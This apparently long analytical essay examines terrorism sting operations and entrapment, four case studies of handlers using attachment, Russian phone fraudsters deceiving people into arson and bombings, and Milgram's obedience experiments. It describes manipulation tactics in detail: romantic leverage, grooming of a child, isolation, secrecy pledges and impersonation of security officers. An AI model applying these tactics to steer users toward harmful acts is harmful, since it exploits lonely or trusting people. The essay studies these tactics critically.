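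The entrapment defence's many failures are weak evidence that the defendants were dangerous. *Accounting for the (Almost Complete) Failure of the Entrapment Defense* (2019) attributes them to several causes, including guilty pleas, a preference for other defences, evidence manipulated by informants or police, and defects in the legal tests. Judges and juries also often infer predisposition from the fact that the inducement worked, as Norris notes, but that reasoning would rule out entrapment for anyone who agreed.

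### Whether a real recruiter would have found them

According to the technology news site Techdirt, the FBI maintains that the people it catches in terrorism stings would have acted without its involvement. Officials also make the more defensible claim that even a target who would never have acted alone might have met a real recruiter and agreed to take part.

In a sentencing memorandum that Norris quotes, prosecutors in the Newburgh case argued that the defendants were dangerous because of "their willingness to submit to a person they thought was a terrorist". They considered it irrelevant whether the defendants had the ability, or "maybe even the inclination", to commit such a crime on their own. Nor did they think it mattered whether a recruiter had any realistic chance of approaching them.

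As in Judge Newman's argument above, $q$ is the chance that a real recruiter reaches the target, and $r$ is the chance that the target acts if one does. The prosecutors treated agreement in the sting as proof that $r$ was high and declined to discuss $q$, but Norris disputes both positions.

On $q$, he cites the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman to argue that nobody has found the highly active recruiters officials feared. Mueller and Stewart (2015) make the same case in *Can Terrorists be Scared Straight?*. They recall that in 2002 intelligence sources were telling reporters that there were between 2,000 and 5,000 trained al-Qaeda operatives in the United States, but almost none were ever found. They also cite Aaronson's observation that no would-be terrorist in the country had become operational after a chance meeting with someone who could supply the means. Aaronson thinks the government's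 argument works better for drugs, because a buyer who doesn't meet the undercover officer will probably find a real dealer. Norris adds that many sting defendants were too inept for a recruiter to want. He quotes Judge Jacobs, who called Cromitie "possibly the last candidate one would pick as the agent of a conspiracy".

On $r$, Norris argues that no terrorist recruiter on record has fixed on one reluctant, inept person and offered ever larger rewards. FBI informants did this, and he gives several reasons why their supervisors let them continue. One former agent told him that agents routinely closed other kinds of investigation, but that "nobody wants to take that responsibility" for closing a terrorism case, in case the suspect later does something. Agents also disliked abandoning an operation after working on it for months. One informant promised a million dollars to Sami Hassoun, a young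 man without a radical ideology. Internal documents show that the FBI worried about entrapment in his case, but it went ahead.

His argument about $r$ is the more convincing of the two. A real recruiter with many prospects would have given up on Cromitie in 2008, so Cromitie's agreement in April 2009, with $250,000 on offer, is weak evidence of how he would have responded to a real recruiter.

The argument about $q$ is weaker. Aaronson's observation is about people who could supply the means for an attack, but a simple attack requires very little. Armed groups have also recruited people online from other countries, with no operative nearby. Some targets look for a recruiter themselves, as Soufan said Shah did, and for them $q$ may be fairly high. $q$ also depends on how many recruiters there are and whom they contact, so it can rise even if the target doesn't change.

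### The people who refused

An attorney told Norris that an FBI agent had called one sting a test that the defendant failed. Failing such a test is evidence that someone is dangerous only if harmless people usually pass it, and nobody has counted how many do.

Suppose informants make the same offer to 10,000 people, one of whom is already planning an attack. He accepts, and so do 1% of the others, tempted by money or friendship. About 101 people accept, and only one of them was already planning an attack. Now suppose the informants use good intelligence to choose the 10,000, so that 100 of them are already planning attacks. If all 100 accept, along with 1% of the rest, about half of the 199 who accept were planning attacks before the offer.

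The same offer and acceptance mean very different things in the two cases, so much depends on why the police chose each person. According to research Norris cites, people who sympathise with terrorists outnumber terrorists by thousands to one, so a sting that selects people for their opinions alone is much closer to the first case.

Cases in which an approach failed are hard to find. Norris describes two, and the authorities prosecuted both men anyway. An informant failed to induce Al-Akili, who found out what was happening and publicised it. The FBI arrested him the day before he planned to criticise the bureau at a press conference. The charge rested on a Facebook picture of him holding a weapon, which he could not legally possess because of an earlier conviction. Samy Hamzeh gave up the idea of terrorism after imams convinced him that his religion forbade it, but informants then pressured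 him into an illegal weapons deal. He pleaded guilty, and Aziz lists his case among the failed entrapment defences, so he appears in the sting data as a conviction even though he had turned away from violence.

Targets who stopped answering leave no such record. Aaronson put the number of paid FBI informants at about 15,000. If each had approached one person, the 317 cases would be about 2% of those approached, and if each had approached ten, about 0.2%. Many informants probably only listened, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates, but they show how little we can infer from the number of prosecutions about how often people agree.

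Informants also choose whom to work on, and they have an incentive to produce suspects. The FBI has paid some of them more than $200,000 and offered others leniency over criminal or immigration charges. An informant who reports that somebody poses no threat is unlikely to get either. One former agent told Norris that informants may feel they have to find "some vulnerable person who could be roped into doing something".

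Choosing people who are easy to manipulate is different from choosing people who already want to act. It raises the share who agree, but not necessarily the share who would have acted alone. Sting defendants are therefore probably easier to persuade than most people, and a high rate of agreement among them would not generalize to everyone else.

### Suspects without an informant

Researchers would need to compare sting targets with similar people whom no informant had worked on to estimate what the targets would have done alone. Mueller and Stewart describe one such person, a 25-year-old in northern Virginia. In 2010 he posed with weapons on Facebook and told a woman in New Orleans that he would set off explosives on the Washington Metro the next day. The FBI had known about him for only a week and arrested him at once. He had no explosives. He received time served and two years of supervised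 release, and he seems never to have committed terrorism. Mueller and Stewart think a fatherly informant could quite possibly have moved him towards an attack if given a few more months.

Mueller and Stewart also cite an FBI statement that the authorities arrest or detain three times as many would-be terrorists on minor charges as in cases that lead to terrorism indictments. They say that few, if any, of these people seem to have later moved towards terrorist violence in the United States. This is some evidence that such people rarely act without a handler. But the authorities had let all of them know they were being watched and had deported some, so what they did is a poor guide to what they would have done if left alone.

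A warning does not always deter people. The FBI visited a 20-year-old in Kansas who had posted about dying in jihad, and he told the agents that he planned to kill other soldiers after he joined the army. The army refused to take him, but he still wanted to fight. Informants then won his trust, and police arrested him as he tried to arm a fake 1,000-pound bomb outside Fort Riley. His intention clearly predated the informants. We still don't know whether he would have attacked anyone without them, because they arrived before he had tried.

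### What the state supplied

How far a target gets in a sting depends largely on the police. An attorney told Norris that the authorities at first thought it too risky to give suspects fake bombs, in case they escaped and carried out a real attack. The case of the Liberty City Seven, a group whom an informant had drawn into a supposed plot, then led to mistrials. According to a former agent, the FBI responded by adding "bells and whistles" to win convictions, including fake bombs with buttons for suspects to press. Later stings therefore recorded more attempts and less talk because agents wanted stronger cases. The change is not evidence that targets had become more committed.

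Agents may also influence how serious the plot looks. In recorded conversations about Sami Osmakac, a poor and mentally ill man, FBI agents liked the idea of offering him several explosive devices because it would allow a "much bigger charge". They wanted the informant to steer him towards government targets, which would bring a harsher penalty. They also doubted that he could plan anything and worried that he might not turn up to a meeting.

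Such help was common. By Mueller and Stewart's count, undercover operatives were involved in 15 of 21 plots to do damage in the United States that the authorities disrupted between 2010 and early 2015. In most of those 15, the operatives outnumbered the would-be terrorists.

Someone who presses a button believing that it will kill people has shown far more willingness than someone who only talks about killing. But in many stings, the target presses it only after other people have found the weapon, arranged the transport and kept the plan moving. A handler who can only send messages has to get the target to do all of that, and stings provide very little evidence of how many targets would do it.

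## Attachment as a means of pressure

A handler with no weapons or money to give can still use the relationship to apply pressure, because a target may act to keep someone, please them or get them back. Undercover officers and informants have put this kind of pressure on suspects through romance, friendship and religious guidance, sometimes on purpose and sometimes as a by-product of winning their trust.

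Most targets have several motives at once, and a useful way to tell them apart is to ask what would make the target stop. Someone acting for a cause would probably do the same for any recruiter who shared it. Someone acting for money would take it from anybody, and someone acting out of fear stops once they feel safe. Someone acting out of attachment needs one particular person. We therefore learn the most about a target's motives when that person leaves, threatens to leave or asks for something the target does not want to do.

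Cash mattered much less in the four police operations below than it did in Newburgh. The handlers mainly offered affection, company or approval, and in two cases a lot of practical help.

### Khalil Abu-Rayyan

Abu-Rayyan was 21 and delivered pizzas in Detroit for his father's shop. According to CNN, which reconstructed the case from court documents, he was lonely, had never had a girlfriend and had watched Islamic State videos since 2014. In October 2015 police stopped him for speeding and found a revolver and marijuana in his car. He became suicidal while the case was pending.

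In early December a woman calling herself Ghaada contacted Abu-Rayyan on Twitter. Within days they were planning a wedding, although they had never met. When he said he and his father would visit her to arrange it, she stopped replying. Two days later he heard from "Jannah", who said she was 19 and that her husband had died in the war in Syria and Iraq. She wanted to carry out a suicide attack with Abu-Rayyan as an expression of their love. Jannah was an undercover FBI employee. Ghaada was also an invented persona, but prosecutors declined to say which agency, if any, employed the person behind her.

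Abu-Rayyan soon grew attached to Jannah ("Its like i knew you all my life") and spent much of his time trying to change her mind, repeatedly urging her to give up the attack and marry him. He once wrote, "I cant be in this game." On 2 February 2016, after about seven weeks of contact, he told her on the phone that he planned to kill himself. She answered that his religion allowed this only as part of jihad. In a recording of the call obtained by The Intercept, she asked whether he was thinking of hurting himself or somebody else. He said he "would not like to hurt somebody else" and that hurting only himself would be easier because he wouldn't get in trouble. The FBI arrested him two days later.

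He had also told Jannah that he wanted to kill the policeman who stopped him, and that he had once prepared to shoot people at a large church until his father found the gun and ammunition. Some of his claims to her were false. For example, he said he had an AK-47, but agents found no trace of one. After his arrest he said he had been trying to impress her.

The *Government's Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Revocation of Detention Order* (2016) responds to this explanation by listing thirteen items from before Jannah's first contact, which it dates to around 15 December 2015. At 12, Abu-Rayyan had told a teacher that he dreamed of shooting everyone in his class. By November 2014 he was sharing Islamic State execution videos. After his arrest in October 2015, he filled a new phone with pictures of killings and sent one to his brother. In November he tried to buy a second pistol, and when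 the sale fell through he went to a range to practise with assault rifles. The last item is a message to his brother on 12 December, saying that this would be "a perfect time" for a martyrdom operation. According to CNN's dates, Ghaada was already in touch with him by then, although in the messages CNN quotes she talks about marriage, not violence.

The prosecution's list is good evidence that Jannah did not give him the idea of violence. It is also a reason to take the story about the church seriously, even though he told it to someone he wanted to impress. But there is no sign that attachment to her moved him closer to an attack. In seven weeks he acquired no weapon and made no plan with her. He wanted a wife, and the attack Jannah was asking for would have killed them both, so his attachment gave him a reason to argue against it.

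The government never charged him with terrorism. He pleaded guilty to two gun offences he had committed before he had contact with either woman, and no court decided whether Jannah had entrapped him. The sentencing guideline range was 15 to 21 months, but the judge sentenced him to 60, largely because of what he had told Jannah about the church and the policeman.

### Eric McDavid

The informant in Eric McDavid's case held out the possibility of romance after the attack. McDavid was 26 when he met "Anna" at a gathering of anarchists in Iowa in August 2004. The Intercept's *An FBI Informant Seduced Eric McDavid Into a Bomb Plot* (2015) describes her as a paid FBI informant whom the authorities had recruited when she was a 17-year-old college student. McDavid drifted around the country but was not isolated, since he had friends, a political circle and parents he could stay with. The FBI seems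 to have become interested in him in February 2005, after arresting a friend of his for planting incendiary devices.

He and Anna were in contact for about seventeen months, much of it by email. They met at another gathering in 2005, again at his parents' house that November, and then for six days at a cabin in January 2006. In June 2005 she wrote to him, "I think you and I could be great." Before their next meeting, he wrote that she was never far from his thoughts. FBI behavioural specialists later reviewed his messages. Anna testified that they told her that if he made another advance, she should say the mission came first and romance could wait, rather than reject him outright. In November he asked her whether their relationship was to stay "professional", and she said she wasn't sure how she felt.

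McDavid was still slow to act. After the 2005 gathering he dropped out of contact with Anna, and the FBI revived the plan by sending her to California with a story about a sick aunt. It rented the cabin, leased a car and wrote instructions for a device that would not work. Two younger activists, Lauren Weiner and Zachary Jenson, joined them. In the recordings, Anna repeatedly demands a plan from the others, who avoid making one. The group looked at a dam and a forest genetics institute and bought supplies. McDavid tried once to mix the ingredients, but the bowl cracked. Anna walked out and told her FBI supervisor that she couldn't go on, and agents arrested the other three the next day.

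A jury convicted McDavid in 2007, and the judge sentenced him to 235 months in prison. Three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States of America v. Eric McDavid* (2010). They found that he had proposed the bombing, shown no reluctance and acted from ideology. McDavid had compared his treatment with that of a man named Poehlman, whom an agent had also led on romantically. The judges replied that Poehlman's agent had repeatedly suggested the crime and that Poehlman had at first resisted. They also thought McDavid's group could have carried out the attack without Anna if it had had more time or been more careful with money.

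These findings depended heavily on testimony from Anna, Weiner and Jenson. Weiner and Jenson testified in return for lighter sentences. Anna was the only source for an unrecorded conversation in which McDavid supposedly described his plan for making bombs. Jenson later swore that the government had bullied him into supporting its account.

At the trial a prosecutor called the romance "a bit of a red herring", and Anna said that the FBI no longer had McDavid's love letters. In November 2014 prosecutors disclosed about 2,500 pages that the defence had never received, including messages in which McDavid declared his feelings and records of a lie-detector test that the FBI had requested for Anna and then cancelled. In a court filing quoted in KSL's *Convicted 'eco-terrorist' freed amid evidence dispute*, his lawyers argued that Anna had "conditioned sexual fulfillment on completion of the mission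 first". According to the Civil Liberties Defense Center's *Federal Government Agrees To Release Environmental Activist Eric McDavid From Prison* (2015), a judge freed him on 8 January 2015 at the joint request of the defence and the Justice Department. He had served almost nine years. As part of a deal, he pleaded guilty to a lesser conspiracy charge with a maximum sentence of five years.

Prosecutors told The Intercept that they had to disclose only eleven of the withheld documents and had no sign that their failure to do so was more than a mistake. The trial judge later called the failure inadvertent. Fifth Estate's *Green Scare Prisoner Eric McDavid Freed From Prison* mentions one letter and ten emails among the late disclosures, presumably the same eleven documents. McDavid's lawyers said that extensive surveillance before Anna influenced him had found no predisposition to commit the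 crime.

The letters are strong evidence that McDavid was attached to Anna and that the FBI knew it. They do not show that he would have stayed out of the plot if she had organised the group without showing romantic interest in him. There is no report that Anna offered Weiner or Jenson a romance, yet both travelled across the country to the cabin and helped scout targets and buy supplies. Company, free lodging and someone to keep organising things were apparently enough to get them to do this. Romance may have made McDavid more willing than they were, but the three acted in much the same way.

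### John Nuttall and Amanda Korody

John Nuttall and Amanda Korody went furthest of all the targets, placing what they believed were live bombs outside the British Columbia legislature on 1 July 2013. The couple, from Surrey, near Vancouver, were converts to Islam. Burnaby Now's *RCMP terrorism suspects entrapment a "travesty of justice"* describes them as drug-addicted. Holzman (2016) recounts in *Terrorism and Entrapment in the Era of Increased Scrutiny of Police* that a neighbour overheard Nuttall voicing violent religious beliefs on the phone in 2012. A psychiatric nurse who visited him found no mental illness but thought he might be developmentally delayed.

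According to the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *R. v. Nuttall* (2014), an undercover policeman, "Officer A", asked Nuttall at a petrol station on 2 March 2013 to help him find his missing niece. Nuttall told him the same day that he had plans for jihad but needed money and equipment. The two had no relationship yet, so attachment can't explain the remark.

Over the next four months Officer A gave Nuttall small jobs that seemed criminal, took the couple on several trips and told Nuttall that he now belonged to a jihadist organisation. He also offered to finance an attack. The Intercept's *Court Throws Out Terrorism Conviction in Canada, Citing Police Entrapment* (2016) reports that officers showed Nuttall 20,000 Canadian dollars in cash. When no workable plan appeared, Officer A got angry and threatened to expel him from the group. For someone with few friends, that threat works through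 attachment, because he stands to lose the relationship.

Nuttall stalled mainly by being impractical. He wanted to fire rockets at the legislature or free prisoners from Guantanamo Bay. In mid-June the officers put the couple up in a hotel in Kelowna for three days to plan, but the couple got nothing done. While there, they complained to the supposed leader of the organisation that Officer A was pressing them into something quick when they wanted to work on rockets.

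Officer A then removed the remaining obstacles. He promised the explosives, drove the couple to the shops, found them a motel room to work in and said he would do what he could to keep them alive. They assembled the devices within four days of their first shopping trip. Police made sure the devices could not explode, and Officer A drove the couple to the legislature to plant them.

A jury convicted the couple in June 2015, but Justice Catherine Bruce stayed the proceedings in July 2016 because the police had entrapped them. She found that the police had exploited the couple's isolation and their "desperation for friendship with Officer A". Blue Line's *Charges stayed for entrapment* quotes her as writing, "He was their leader and they were his disciples." She found that Officer A had taken the role of spiritual adviser and used it to steer them towards violence, and that the police had quashed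 their doubts about whether their faith justified the attack. She also found that the operation had made them fear for their lives if they let the organisation down.

The appeal judges disagreed with Bruce about the fear. Justice Elizabeth Bennett wrote in December 2018 that the couple placed the bombs "because they wanted to do violent jihad", not because they feared for their lives. Pender Litigation's *Undercover Operation Was "A Travesty of Justice"*, an account by Korody's lawyers, reports that the court also accepted that the police had reasonable grounds for suspicion, which Bruce had denied. But Bennett held that officers had "pushed and pushed and pushed" for a workable plan. CFJC Today's *B.C. Appeal Court upholds stay in terror case over alleged bomb plot* (2018) reports that all three judges upheld the finding of entrapment despite some errors in Bruce's analysis. The Public Prosecution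 Service of Canada's *Judicial Stay in Terrorism Case Upheld by Court of Appeal* (2018) confirms that the stay stands.

If Bennett is right about the fear, the likely causes are belief, attachment and material help. Belief explains why the couple were willing to bomb something, but not why they acted in July 2013, since Nuttall had been voicing violent views for about a year without making progress toward an attack. That spring they gained a friend who organised their days and dealt with each practical problem as it came up. Attachment probably kept them in the operation long enough for the practical help to matter. I put more weight on the help, because the couple were already devoted to Officer A in Kelowna and still produced nothing when he left the planning to them.

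### Thomas Carrick

"Thomas Carrick" is the courts' name for a boy in the Australian state of Victoria who was 13 when police began to investigate him. The Children's Court of Victoria described him in *CDPP v Carrick (a pseudonym)* (2023) as autistic, friendless and fixated on Islamic State, with an IQ of 71. He had threatened other pupils and sent one of them a picture of a beheaded body. In April 2021 his parents asked the police for help because he was watching Islamic State videos and had asked his mother to buy ingredients for a bomb.

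Victoria Police set up a support programme with a case manager and an imam, alongside the boy's own psychologist. A police psychologist thought the boy had no real ideology and that his interest in Islamic State was the kind of narrow interest common in autism. On 22 July the boy's psychologist reported that his violent fantasies seemed to have waned since the police became involved. A week later an undercover officer began messaging him, without his parents or psychologist knowing.

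The officer chatted with the boy on 55 of the next 71 days, often more than once a day, during school breaks and late at night. The officer played two personas, a 24-year-old Muslim man in New South Wales and a more extreme man overseas. Most of the 1,400 pages of chats are about food, girls, school, football and aircraft. The boy sent a photo of himself and a copy of his homework, and worried about one persona's mother. A psychologist advising the investigators noticed that the boy was telling stories that didn't seem true, possibly to endear himself to his new friend.

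The officer offered friendship and approval. The more extreme persona told the boy that he would make a good sniper or suicide bomber, and praised his plan to make a bomb or kill a police officer. But when the boy asked whether it was all right to kill primary school children, the persona rebuked him at once. The officer accepted in testimony that the boy had little ability to carry out such attacks and was "living a bit of a fantasy life online".

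The decision records no clear objection to violence from the boy. In the first chat he asked whether the persona was a spy, and he later said that he didn't feel "mentally right". He asked whether Islamic State had a children's section. He sent the officer a photo of himself holding a knife with "ISIS" written on it, and police later found a knife in his bedroom. Soon after his fourteenth birthday, they charged him with belonging to a terrorist organisation and advocating terrorism, but not with preparing an attack, the offence they had set out to investigate.

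According to the Children's Court of Victoria's *Application for bail by Carrick (a pseudonym)* (2022), a judge granted the boy bail again in October 2022, on very strict conditions, after a court had revoked it. A year later Magistrate Fleming permanently stayed the prosecution. According to Liberty Victoria's *Statement on Entrapment*, Australian law has no entrapment defence, so a stay was the available remedy. Fleming found that the officer had groomed the boy and fed his fixation, and that rehabilitation was "doomed" from the first chat. She attributed a change in his online behaviour in September directly to the two personas.

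Of the four cases, this one comes closest to comparing the same person before and after a handler arrived. The psychologist's report of 22 July suggests that the boy was improving, and he later copied the officer's racist language, which is fairly direct evidence of influence. But police had told a senior officer in July that counselling was not working, and Fleming did not trust, as a witness, the detective who reported that the boy was getting worse. By early September the boy was also in touch with someone who appeared to be in Syria and who discussed attacks with him. The personas probably made his talk more extreme, but it is hard to say by how much.

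### Who moved and who resisted

| Target | Length of contact | How violence would affect the relationship | Practical help | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu-Rayyan | About 7 weeks with Jannah | It would end it, since both would die | None | Talk |
| Carrick | 10 weeks | Violent talk won approval | None | Talk, plus a photo with a knife |
| McDavid | 17 months, with long gaps | Romance might follow the mission | Cabin, car, money and instructions | Preparation |
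| Nuttall and Korody | 4 months | They needed a plan to stay in the group | Explosives, transport and a place to work | Attempt |

The strength of their attachment does not explain this pattern well. Abu-Rayyan was at least as attached as McDavid, and he was the only one who openly argued with his handler against violence. McDavid, Nuttall and Korody stalled by drifting and changing the subject, and each time their handlers came back with a new trip or a new offer of help.

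Practical help fits the pattern better. The targets who went beyond talk had a handler who met them in person, drove them around and supplied what they lacked. Abu-Rayyan and Carrick had handlers who could only write or call, as an AI companion would, and neither began preparing an attack with them. But four cases are too few to separate the effect of practical help from the other differences between them. Carrick was a child, while McDavid and Nuttall each had at least one companion in the plot. The police also chose when to stop, and seven weeks after first speaking to Officer A, Nuttall too had done little more than talk and run errands.

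The effect of attachment may also depend on what the relationship seemed to require. Jannah was asking Abu-Rayyan to give up the future he wanted with her, while Anna and Officer A made cooperation look like the way to keep or gain something. A handler who understood this difference would probably have been better at persuading Abu-Rayyan than Jannah was.

Attachment had a clearer effect on what people said. Abu-Rayyan described a rifle that didn't exist, Carrick seems to have made up stories to impress his friend, and McDavid maintains that he talked about bombs because he wanted to sleep with Anna. McDavid has an obvious reason to say so, but the other two cases make his account plausible. A target who wants to please a handler will tend to sound more dangerous than he is, so the messages that police and prosecutors rely on become less trustworthy as the attachment grows stronger.

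Police also chose most of these people because they already seemed interested in violence. Abu-Rayyan, Nuttall and Carrick had all expressed violent ideas before any undercover officer spoke to them, and McDavid's is the only case in which there is serious dispute about who raised the idea first. The four cases are therefore poor evidence about whether attachment could lead someone with no interest in violence to hurt another person.

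## Deception and obedience: harmful acts by people who did not choose violence

Most of the people in the police operations above had talked about violence before an undercover officer contacted them. Since 2022, telephone fraudsters have got many Russians with no apparent interest in violence to set fire to public buildings and, more recently, to carry bombs. Many of them thought they were helping the police.

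### Persuasion, deception and obedience

A handler who persuades a target changes what the target wants or thinks is right, so the target knows what the act is and endorses it. A handler can instead deceive the target about the facts without changing the target's values. A target who obeys acts because of who is giving the order, and may think the act is wrong while doing it.

One way to tell these apart is to ask what the target would do on learning the truth. A man whose recruiter has convinced him that an attack is justified may not care that the recruiter lied about his name. Someone who thinks a bag contains money will put it down on learning that it contains a bomb. Someone obeying a supposed police officer has no reason to continue after learning that the officer is a fraudster. Real cases are usually mixed, and threats can add fear. The Moscow Times' *Phone Scammers Coax Russians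 to Set Fire to Military Offices* (2023) reports that a 62-year-old woman in Kazan told investigators that callers had threatened to kill her daughter.

A handler can deceive someone about the act itself or only about the reasons for it. In December 2025 police in the southern Russian town of Volgodonsk stopped a 16-year-old girl carrying a rucksack near the city hall. Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan, two Russian journalists writing for the think tank CEPA, report that callers posing as officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, had told her it held money for a corrupt official. It actually held a bomb that would almost certainly have killed her. Because she didn't know this, her behaviour is no evidence that she would knowingly hurt anyone. Someone who burns a building in the belief that criminals are hiding inside knows about the fire and is wrong about the purpose, so that behaviour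 is some evidence of what people will knowingly do when an official tells them to.

### The Russian telephone frauds

On 15 November 2023 Ekaterina Babaeva and her 17-year-old son Maxim attacked a military enlistment office in the Nizhny Novgorod region. He threw a petrol bomb while she streamed video to callers who had convinced them both that the attack was an FSB operation. Another of her sons was an airborne officer fighting in Ukraine. A military court sentenced her to 13 years and Maxim to four and a half.

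*The police are already looking for you. I'm a scammer* (2025), an investigation by the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona, counted 187 attacks arranged by callers: 6 in 2022, 89 in 2023 and 92 in 2024. Over the same years, arson attacks motivated by opposition to the war fell from 71 to 21 to one. In another 105 cases, Mediazona found a different motive or could not establish one, so 187 may be too low. It also counted at least 47 attacks on polling stations during the March 2024 presidential election, apparently in addition to the 187.

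The attacks came in waves. At least 37 took place between 29 July and 3 August 2023, and 65 between 13 and 27 December 2024. The Moscow Times' *Russian Police Arrest 44 Amid Wave of Arson Attacks* (2024) quotes a similar Interior Ministry count for part of the December wave, 55 crimes between 18 and 26 December. Russians can't have become much easier to deceive in mid-December, so the callers presumably started asking far more people. The yearly totals therefore depend heavily on how hard the callers were trying.

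Mediazona read 45 published verdicts, 24 of which recount the defendant's testimony in detail. The callers first claimed to be bank employees, police or FSB officers and said the target's money was in danger. They then offered to rescue it, usually by having the target transfer savings and take out loans. Later they said the thieves were hiding in an enlistment office or a bank and the security services needed help to catch them. They told targets that helping was a civic duty and would get their money back.

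Callers made this story harder to check by telling people not to discuss the matter with anyone, and some targets signed supposed secrecy agreements. Several callers often worked on one person. An 82-year-old woman in Perm spoke to them 155 times in nine days. Relatives and colleagues who found out sometimes failed to stop the attack. A cleaner named Elena Degtereva pushed past her son when he told her the callers were fraudsters, and a clerk named Zhanna Romanovskaya assured her boss that she was working with the FSB.

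The targets mostly attacked property. Of 132 cases in which Mediazona knew the charges, 79 were for property damage, and only three were for attempted murder or attempted assault on an officer. Prosecutors charged 28 cases as terrorism, though the acts were much like those for which other people received suspended sentences. Meduza's *Arson by proxy* summarises the first 16 cases, up to April 2023. Eleven of those attackers were over 55, and most of the attacks did no damage.

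None of the convicted arsonists had a clear anti-war stance, and the courts' character references often described them as patriots who supported the president. What people said during the attacks could be badly misleading. In the first known case, in August 2022, 65-year-old Yelena Belova burned a military official's car and shouted pro-Ukrainian slogans as police arrested her. Anti-war channels celebrated, but her relatives said she supported the war. Meduza reports that the callers had told her the police were bandits and instructed her what to say to them.

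### People who refused

Mediazona says that conversations with these callers usually end once the victims have lost their money, leaving them with debts and no savings. Others refused when the callers demanded arson. Vladimir Vaitzel, from the Sverdlovsk region, did not believe a story about soldiers planning a terrorist attack and said no. The "FSB officer" then threatened his family, and Vaitzel later stood trial for arson.

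In December 2024 an 18-year-old Moscow student, Petr Vetchinkin, killed himself after a day of calls and messages from strangers. His mother said he had refused to carry out a terrorist act for them. In a tally of attacks, his case would count as a failure for the callers, even though their pressure may have contributed to his death.

Звезда's *Киев пытался использовать обманутую пенсионерку из Сочи для теракта* (2026), a Russian television report using FSB material, describes a more recent refusal that ended better. Callers who had already defrauded a pensioner in Sochi pressed her to put a bomb under a soldier's car, but she called the emergency number instead. The authorities like to publicise such cases, but here too we don't know how many people were targeted in total.

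### Whether deception is a convenient defence

Many Russians do not believe the defendants. Commenters on news reports typically say that the arsonists took money and then pretended to the investigator that they were naive. Some evidence supports this. The Moscow Times' *Wave of Attempted Arson Attacks Hits Russia* cites a law enforcement source who told the state news agency TASS that online fraudsters had offered the December 2024 attackers money. According to the verdict against one woman convicted of attacking a ballot box, she had answered an offer of 30,000 roubles. Defendants also have a reason to blame callers, because courts usually treat deceived arsonists more leniently than anti-war ones. Of the 56 cases where Mediazona knew the outcome, 30 ended in suspended sentences.

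But much of the evidence does not depend on what defendants said after their arrest. Degtereva's son and Romanovskaya's boss heard about the supposed operation before the fires. Transfers and loans leave bank records, and some callers stayed on the line during the arrest and argued with the police. The state also acknowledged early on that the frauds were real. Meduza's *Russian authorities issue warning over phone scammers* (2023) reports that prosecutors and the Interior Ministry warned the public in August 2023 that callers were tricking or pressuring people into arson.

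Deception is also a weak defence in Russia. The Moscow Times' *Russia Saw 40% Surge in Terrorism Cases in 2024* (2025) quotes investigators as saying that accomplices are criminally liable whether or not anyone coerced them. In the verdicts that Mediazona read, 39 of the 45 defendants confessed fully. Judges wrote in 26 cases that callers had deceived the defendant, but in 11 of those they also found that the defendant had colluded with the callers. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *St Petersburg pensioner jailed for 10 years* (2025) reports a 10-year sentence for a woman who received hundreds of calls in the month before she attempted arson. The New Times (2025) reports a 14-year sentence for a man in Yekaterinburg who said he had followed callers' orders.

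Some of the 187 attackers were probably willing and paid, like the online recruits in the next section. That seems unlikely for most of them, given how many had first handed over their own savings.

The Russian authorities' claims about who was calling deserve more suspicion. *Fraudsters from the FSB* (2025), by the human rights group Memorial, analyses 33 wartime prosecutions in which the supposed Ukrainian contact was very probably working for Russian security. These cases look different from the telephone frauds, since many of the defendants had openly opposed the war or tried to contact Ukrainian forces. But they show that a Ukrainian number and a claim to be calling from Kyiv are weak evidence of who is calling. Mediazona found it unclear who had brought the call centres into the war.

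### Counts and killings since 2024

No total later than Mediazona's 187 seems to exist. Small Wars Journal's overview *Scammers, Saps, and Saboteurs* (2026) still used that figure in May 2026. CEPA mentions thousands of arrests, but it gives no source for the number, and its count includes people who splashed paint on buildings. ПАИ's *Телефонные мошенники хотят сделать своих жертв террористами* (2026) reports, without a figure, that investigators in the Pskov region said in September 2026 that cases were rising across Russia.

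There is better evidence that the acts became deadlier. In August 2025 the FSB said fraudsters had given five elderly women explosives disguised as household items to deliver to soldiers, according to The Moscow Times' *FSB Accuses Ukraine of Using Elderly Russian Women as Suicide Bombers* (2025). The blasts would have killed the women too. TASS's *Remote detonation of explosive devices kills three police officers* (2026) reports that two Moscow bombings, on 24 December 2025 and 24 February 2026, killed three police officers. The Interior Ministry blamed the bombings on people acting under callers' influence. Small Wars Journal reports that both carriers also died, so neither can explain what he thought he was carrying.

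Carrying a bag takes less obedience than starting a fire, provided the carrier doesn't know what is in the bag. The move from arson to bombs therefore does not show that callers became better at making people accept violence. A killing on 13 March is harder to explain this way. According to Small Wars Journal, callers coerced a 20-year-old footballer into robbing a woman's house and killing the person inside. The woman's 16-year-old daughter let him in because the callers had convinced her that he was a law enforcement officer. The daughter was deceived about what would happen, but the footballer must have known that he was killing someone.

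Similar methods have worked in Ukraine. New Lines Magazine's *Russia's New Weapon* describes a Ukrainian woman whose Russian contact told her she was delivering money. She was actually carrying a bomb, which he or his colleagues set off remotely. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, says that Russian agents posed as its officers to get two residents of Zaporizhzhia to attempt arson. These cases suggest that the frauds don't depend mainly on something peculiar to Russia. Small Wars Journal stresses Russians' trust in the security services, while Soldatov and Borogan stress Russians' fear of them. Both probably contribute, but people elsewhere also obey callers who claim to be police. In *A Hoax Most Cruel* (2005), the journalist Andrew Wolfson described how a man claiming to be a police officer phoned American restaurants for years and got managers to strip-search their staff.

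### Milgram's experiments

The best-known research on obedience began at Yale University in 1961. Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were taking part in a memory study. An experimenter instructed each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch at a time from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) reported that 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts.

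His book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes the variations, several of which changed the result dramatically.

| Variation | Participants who obeyed to the end |
|---|---|
| Someone else works the switches while the participant assists | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| The actor is in another room | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| The actor is in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The participant has to hold the actor's hand on a metal plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
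| The experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two other supposed volunteers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

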